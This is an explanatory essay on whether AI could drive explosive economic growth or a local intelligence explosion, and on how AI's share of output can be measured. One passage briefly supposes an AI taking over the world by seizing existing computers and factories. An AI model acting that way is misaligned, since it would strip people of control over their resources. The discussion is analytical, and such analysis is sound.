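That explains what changed, but an input that stays constant can still be the limiting one. Suppose a hospital has one surgeon, and better equipment raises operations from one a day to five. The number of surgeons never changed, so it can't explain the increase. A second surgeon might still double the number of operations, if patients are waiting for the surgeon, or add none, if they are waiting for the only operating theatre. The hospital's past output is the same in both cases. Likewise, growth with unchanging brains shows that progress is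 possible without better brains, but not how much they would add.

The total amount of human thinking has also grown. By Vinding's own account, thousands of times as many people were alive in 1500 as in 20,000 BC, and in the ideas feedback loop, growth sped up because there were more people. But his evidence rules out the most extreme version of the cognition-centred model, in which the quality of a brain strictly caps what its owner can produce. If that were true, output per person couldn't have risen fiftyfold.

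Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky points out that no number of chimpanzees could do a human researcher's work. He infers that larger or faster minds add more than extra minds do, and that better-designed minds add the most. Hanson told AI Impacts that, according to research on human uniqueness, language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its overall structure. These improvements mainly let people build on one another's discoveries. If so, a modest change in minds can transform growth, as Yudkowsky claims, but most of the benefit may go to a large group that shares what it learns.

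Vinding also argues that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, while world growth has slowed since the 1960s. This is weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all mental work, because the tasks machines can't yet do can hold growth down until machines have taken over most of that work. Vinding doubts that skills such as planning or programming would matter more than arithmetic did, because making better hardware depends heavily on the hardware that already exists. The physical economy limits how fast progress can be, but on Binder's figures it could still grow many times faster than it does now.

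### Fast growth without a local explosion

Vinding finds Hanson hard to place in either model. Hanson doubts that one self-improving machine could overtake the world, but expects AI to speed up the whole economy greatly. These views are compatible because the growth of the world economy and one project's share of it are different quantities.

Suppose a project starts with a share s of world output and grows at a continuous rate p, while the rest of the world grows at a rate w. The project catches up with the rest of the world after

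ln((1 − s)/s) / (p − w) years

How a project's share of world output changes depends only on the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's. If everybody's output doubles each year, the project's share stays the same. The table gives the doubling time that a project would need if it started with a thousandth of world output.

| Time to match the rest of the world | If the rest grows 3% a year | If the rest doubles every year |
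|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 11.5 months | 6 months |
| One year | 37 days | 33 days |
| Four weeks | 2.8 days | 2.8 days |

To match the rest of the world within weeks, the project has to double every few days, whether or not the rest of the economy is booming. Evidence that AI could double world output in a year therefore does little to show that a local explosion is possible.

A fast-growing world economy doesn't need a separable driver. In Binder's calculation, robots and computing are ordinary products that hundreds of industries help to make, and the economy can double in about a year without any one industry growing faster than the rest. Hanson's favourite example is an economy of brain emulations, which are computer programs that reproduce scanned human brains. Owners could turn computers into skilled workers by running more copies. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson expected such an economy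 to double in a month to a year, but objects that it has more minds without having better ones. Hanson answered that he had left better minds out to keep the model simple, and that this did not mean their effect was negligible.

One reader of Vinding's argument accepted most of the tool-centred model but still expected explosive growth, because the loop through chip production could work even if thinking is only one of many limits and machines overtake people gradually. Vinding calls this the most plausible route to explosive growth but doubts that hardware and energy production would expand so quickly. He gives less than a 20% chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year.

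For a local explosion, the project must also have something that others can't buy or quickly copy, and this must let it grow much faster than its suppliers do. Hanson can imagine this happening with brain emulations, because an emulation that almost works is of little use, so the first team to finish one could gain a lot at once. For ordinary AI software, a widening gap between the leading project and its nearest rivals would be evidence for a local explosion, but rapid progress by all of them would not.

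A project could also take over the world without making it richer. If an AI seized existing computers and factories, its share of world output would rise even if the total stayed the same. That would require a separate and very powerful driver, but the world economy might not double in a year.

Leaks between AI projects would not necessarily help people keep up. Yudkowsky notes that AIs could exchange improved algorithms, but nobody can install one in a human brain. Even with no local explosion, people might be like a poor country that can't import new technology, while the AI economy around them doubled every year.

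## How can AI's contribution to output be measured separately, and what do the figures show?

To measure AI's contribution to output, economists must first decide which parts of the economy count as AI and then choose a method. In an economy where robots did all the work, one standard method would credit AI with about 2% of growth and another with all of it.

### When chips and software count as one input

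Suppose that output depends on chips, software and electricity, so that Y = F(C, S, E). It would be convenient to combine chips and software into a single index of "machine intelligence", G(C, S), and treat output as depending only on that index and on electricity. Such an index exists only if the rate at which software can replace chips, without changing output, does not depend on the supply of electricity. In symbols,

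∂/∂E [(∂F/∂C) / (∂F/∂S)] = 0

Economists call this condition separability, and a standard reference for it is Leontief's *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* (1947). Masazo Sono had introduced it independently two years earlier, as Frondel and Schmidt note in *Separability* (2008). The condition doesn't require the inputs in the group to be interchangeable or their effects to be additive. Blackorby, Primont and Russell, in a dictionary entry also called *Separability*, describe it as much weaker.

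The function Y = C^0.3 · S^0.3 · E^0.4 passes the test. The rate at which software (S) can replace chips (C) is S/C, which doesn't depend on electricity (E). Chips and software can therefore be combined into the index √(C · S). For any given amount of electricity, four units of chips with one of software produce the same output as two of each.

Two hypothetical data centres both need one unit of electricity per chip. The first has more chips, and the second has better software.

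| | Jobs done with power for 100 chips | Jobs done with power for 50 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips, one job per chip | 100 | 50 |
| 50 chips, 1.5 jobs per chip | 75 | 75 |

The first centre does more work than the second when electricity is plentiful but less when it is scarce, so no single score for each centre's machine intelligence could predict both results. The same problem arises with any outside input that affects the best mix. Millions of copies of a simple, fast system might be more useful in a country with many robots to control, while a few slow, expert systems might be more useful in a country with few robots.

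Fisher (1969), in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, found that even an approximate index requires the condition to hold approximately, unless the functions involved become increasingly irregular as the approximation improves. The condition can also fail in real data for much more familiar groups of inputs. In 1975, Ernst Berndt and David Wood tested whether capital and labour could be grouped separately from energy and materials, and rejected the idea.

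Another way to justify an index is to show that the prices of everything in the group rise and fall in proportion. Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, recommended this approach for capital, but it doesn't work well for AI either. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, while the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls tenfold or more a year, according to Windows on Theory. Most of that fall must come from something other than cheaper hardware, so the prices of chips and software are not moving together.

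Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Felipe and Fisher (2003), in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, call the problems of combining inputs across an economy "insurmountable". *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, however, derives economy-wide relationships from the trade between many different producers, with formulas for how easily one input can replace another. But these relationships can change when trade does. Brown warned that an index of capital may vary with relative prices, which makes predictions from it unreliable. An index of machine intelligence fitted to today's economy could therefore still be useful for describing next year's economy, but much less reliable for an economy doubling every year, because relative prices would change enormously.

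### Four methods and their answers

Suppose that a usable index of AI does exist. The most common method, growth accounting, takes

contribution to growth = input's share of income × growth of the input

In a competitive market, each unit of an input is paid what an additional unit would add to output. If payments for AI make up 10% of all income and the quantity of AI grows by 5%, AI contributes half a percentage point to output growth.

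For output to double in a year, the contributions of all inputs and of productivity must add up to 69.3 log points. The next table assumes that AI causes the acceleration and that everything else grows by 3 log points a year.

| AI's average share of income | Growth in AI needed within the year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 780-fold |
| 25% | 15-fold |
| 50% | 3.9-fold |
| 75% | 2.5-fold |

If power stations, mines and factories also double, AI only has to double with them, whatever its share. So as a one-year doubling approached, growth accounts would have to show a very large AI sector multiplying severalfold, rapid growth in nearly every kind of capital, or rapid growth in total factor productivity. AI's effect on research would appear in total factor productivity. If an AI invents a better battery, for example, the accounts record the gain as productivity that no input explains and don't attribute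 it to AI.

Economists can also compare actual output with an estimate of what it would have been if AI had disappeared or stopped improving. Jones and Tonetti used this counterfactual method to estimate how much growth would have been lost if automation had stopped spreading in 1950. The method can capture AI's effects on research, but the estimated contributions of different inputs need not add up to 100%.

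For example, a data centre needs both AI software and electricity to earn any revenue. Removing either one would eliminate all the revenue, so each one's contribution is 100% and the total is 200%. If the centre has two power stations, either of which could supply all its electricity, removing one would lose no revenue. The two stations' contributions therefore add up to zero, although the centre can't run without at least one of them.

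Interactions between inputs matter less when changes are small. Suppose that output is √(A · K), where A is the quantity of AI and K is other capital. If both grow by 1%, output grows by 1%. Freezing either one loses about half of that gain, and the two losses add up to 100.2% of it. If both double, output doubles, but freezing either one loses 59% of the gain, so the losses add up to 117%. A counterfactual and a growth account can therefore give nearly the same estimate of AI's contribution in an ordinary year but different estimates for a year in which output doubles.

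The Shapley value divides output among the inputs so that their shares total 100%. Each input's share is the average amount it adds when the inputs are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. In the data centre, software adds nothing if it comes first and $100 million if it comes second, so its share is $50 million. Electricity gets the other $50 million.

But this depends on how we list the inputs. If we count power generation and transmission lines separately, there are three essential inputs and six possible orders. Software adds the $100 million only when it comes last, which happens in two of the six, so its contribution falls to $33 million even though nothing in the data centre has changed. The Shapley value is a consistent rule for sharing out a total, but it can't measure how much software "really" contributes.

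AI's share of income is simpler to calculate, as it is the value added by the AI industry divided by world output. It can be compared with the other methods using Binder's fastest-growing economy, which has no human workers. Robots and data centres use less than 2% of that economy's output. The comparison assumes that they use exactly 2%, that everything is sold at cost, and that every industry doubles in a year.

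| Method | AI's contribution |
|---|---|
| Growth accounting | 1.4 of 69.3 log points, or 2% |
| Removing AI | 100%, since nobody else can do the work |
| Shapley value, with AI and everything else as two inputs | 50% |
| Income share | 2% |

All four answers describe the same economy, so a small share of income going to AI is poor evidence against a one-year doubling. If AI is cheap, most of the income in a fully automated economy could go to the owners of mines, land and factories. A collapse in labour's share of income would be a better sign, since machines would be doing nearly all the work.

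### Revenue, investment and adoption

The AI industry's revenue is easier to find than its value added, but it overstates AI's share of output. Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of subscriptions and pays $6 billion of that to a data centre company, which pays $2 billion to an electricity supplier. The three companies' revenues add up to $18 billion, but together they add only $10 billion to output: $4 billion from the AI company, $4 billion from the data centre company and $2 billion from the electricity supplier. AI's value added could therefore be $4 billion, $8 billion or $10 billion, depending on which of these companies we count as part of the AI industry.

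Revenue figures for private AI companies are often unaudited and sometimes come from unnamed sources. Many are "run rates", which multiply one month's revenue by twelve. If a company's monthly revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $2 billion over a year, its run rate at the end is $24 billion, but it has taken in only about $17 billion.

World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, so an AI industry with $100 billion of value added would account for less than 0.1% of it. AI's share could fall even as its use grew, as has happened with computers' share of American business income.

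Even an industry with a tiny share of national income can contribute a lot to GDP growth if it grows fast enough. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% in 2025, which is at least a 21-fold increase, or about 304 log points. If the industry earned 0.1% of national income and its real value added grew at that rate, it contributed about 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. With a share of 0.7%, it would have accounted for all of that year's 2.1% GDP growth. These results depend heavily on the quality adjustment, which is very uncertain.

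Much of AI's benefit may never appear in the AI industry's income. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues in *AI and the Economy* that AI is a form of both capital and labour, an infrastructure, and a technology that almost every industry can use. If a law firm uses AI to prepare contracts in half the time, the gain could go to the AI company, the firm's owners, lawyers who know how to use the system, or clients who pay lower fees. Only the AI company's share is income for the AI industry. Zeytoon-Nejad compares this to electricity, which brought its greatest benefits in the industries that used it.

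Investment in AI affects GDP before the AI does any useful work, because statisticians count a data centre when companies build it. Suppose that American companies spend $200 billion more on data centres than in the year before, in an economy of $30 trillion. If everything comes from American suppliers, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth. If $120 billion of it buys imported equipment, statisticians subtract the imports, and only about 0.3 points remain. Even 0.3 points is too high an estimate of AI's effect if the same builders and money would otherwise have gone into houses or factories.

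The world has no imports, so all $200 billion would count towards world output, but it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to its growth. For output to double in a year, annual investment in the growth model with 5% depreciation would have to rise from about 8% of the capital stock to 74%. A boom in data centres alone could not come close to this, so investment in power stations, mines and machine tools would also have to rise.

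Adoption figures are even harder to convert into growth, because a firm that uses a chatbot to write a few emails counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. To find AI's effect on output, we need to know what adopters produce with it.

### From writing code to finished software

Software is a good place to measure AI's contribution because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year.

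The study covers tools that complete a line of code as a person types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task on their own. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three at successive stages of producing software.

| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
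| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. AI sped up the writing, but people still had to review the changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks.

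At this elasticity, if code and the human work that follows it each make up half the cost of a release, and people don't do any more of that work, unlimited free code raises output by only 26%. To double output, AI would have to do the work that makes up seven-eighths of the cost.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches its users. The number of new apps has grown in four large marketplaces, though only slightly in one. But people's use of new apps during the apps' first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data aren't yet sufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

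The study has other limits. Developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy project, although those in the study were not becoming busier beforehand than the comparison group. The study also measures quality only indirectly and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have been more valuable. In one earlier randomised trial, AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, while other earlier studies of AI agents found gains of 35–40%.

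Estimates for the whole economy depend heavily on which stage is measured. Software is about 2% of the economy, so if every developer gained as much as these did, total output would rise by an estimated 3.6% based on commits, 0.6% based on releases, and zero based on use of new apps. For AI to double the economy in a year, the last stages would have to grow nearly as fast as the first, and the same would have to happen in industries where AI has so far had much less effect.

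### Estimates built up from tasks

Many forecasts of AI's effect on growth start from the tasks it can help with. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu used a version of

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × gain in those tasks × labour's share of their cost

Daron Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks and assumed it would be worth using for about 23% of these within ten years. The average gain in early studies of call centre workers and writers was 27%, and labour's share was 57%. Multiplying these four figures gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. After allowing for additional investment, his estimates for GDP are about 0.12% a year, according to O'Neill and colleagues.

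The calculation is now mainly of historical interest because it used evidence from much weaker AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats it with results from a more recent experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. People in that experiment took 8% less time for each year of progress in the AI models they used. Extending this trend over a decade gives an average productivity gain of 175% in the affected tasks, compared with 27% in the original calculation, and a gain of about 20% for the economy.

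That result is probably too high. It assumes that firms will use AI for the full 19.9% of tasks, and with Acemoglu's figure for adoption it falls to under 5%. The formula also works well only for small changes. Labour in the affected tasks makes up 19.9% × 57%, or about 11%, of all costs. If AI did all of that work at no cost and the economy still needed the tasks in the same proportions, output could rise by at most 13%. It could rise by 20% only if people wanted much more of the work that AI does.

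Other estimates fall between these. O'Neill and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect AI to add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and that a model with separate industries gives 0.25 to 0.6 points. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which economists use to analyse American policy, AI raises GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

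The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect and how quickly firms will adopt it. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, doubling output in a year this way would require AI to take over work that accounts for half of all costs within the year and do it at almost no cost. Everyone it replaced would also have to move immediately to the remaining work. None of these estimates includes a scenario close to that, and most leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research.

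### Simulations and expert forecasts

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the counterfactual method to the future. It compares an "Agent World", in which AI can replace workers and researchers, with a "Tool World", in which AI only helps them. Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions. Growth was faster in the Agent World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6.

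In different places, the report puts the Agent World's economy in 2045 at three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of the Tool World's. These averages are much higher than the typical result because a few simulations produce enormous growth. The typical advantage of 2.6 percentage points a year makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. When AI agents make up at least 90% of researchers, growth in the Agent World is at least 25 percentage points faster than in the Tool World by 2045.

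The most important assumptions are how much computing it takes to run an AI agent and how much people invest in computing. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition has no major costs. The model's structure largely determines which world grows faster, since the supply of people limits growth in the Tool World but not in the Agent World. The Tool World still grew faster in about 2% of simulations, when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

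*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to a standard model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, output per person grows by 1.8% a year in 2100. Growth rises to about 2.1% if AI has effects similar to those of earlier information technology, and to 4.1% if it is comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Even at 4.1%, output per person would take 17 years to double. Under current climate policies, damage from the additional warming cancels about a quarter of the economic gains in the more optimistic case. AI's contribution is easy to separate in this model because Ye and colleagues specify in advance how AI affects everything else.

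The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, instead asked people for their overall judgement. The table gives median forecasts for average annual growth in the United States in 2045–2049. The range runs from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
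|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The American economy would double in about ten years at the top of the economists' range, and in about eight at the top of the AI experts' range. A few people forecast growth far above 10%, which the medians don't reflect.

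These forecasts are good evidence of what informed people believe, but weaker evidence of what will happen. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. Economists cited past technologies, slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages as reasons for caution, but these reasons all come from experience with machines that could do only some human work. The rapid scenario also describes what AI can do, but respondents had to judge how widely firms would use it.

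Respondents disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's suggestion that forecasters mostly disagree about AI's capabilities. If the survey is right, AI could reach every milestone in the rapid scenario by 2030 and people could still disagree about whether growth would be 3% or 30%.
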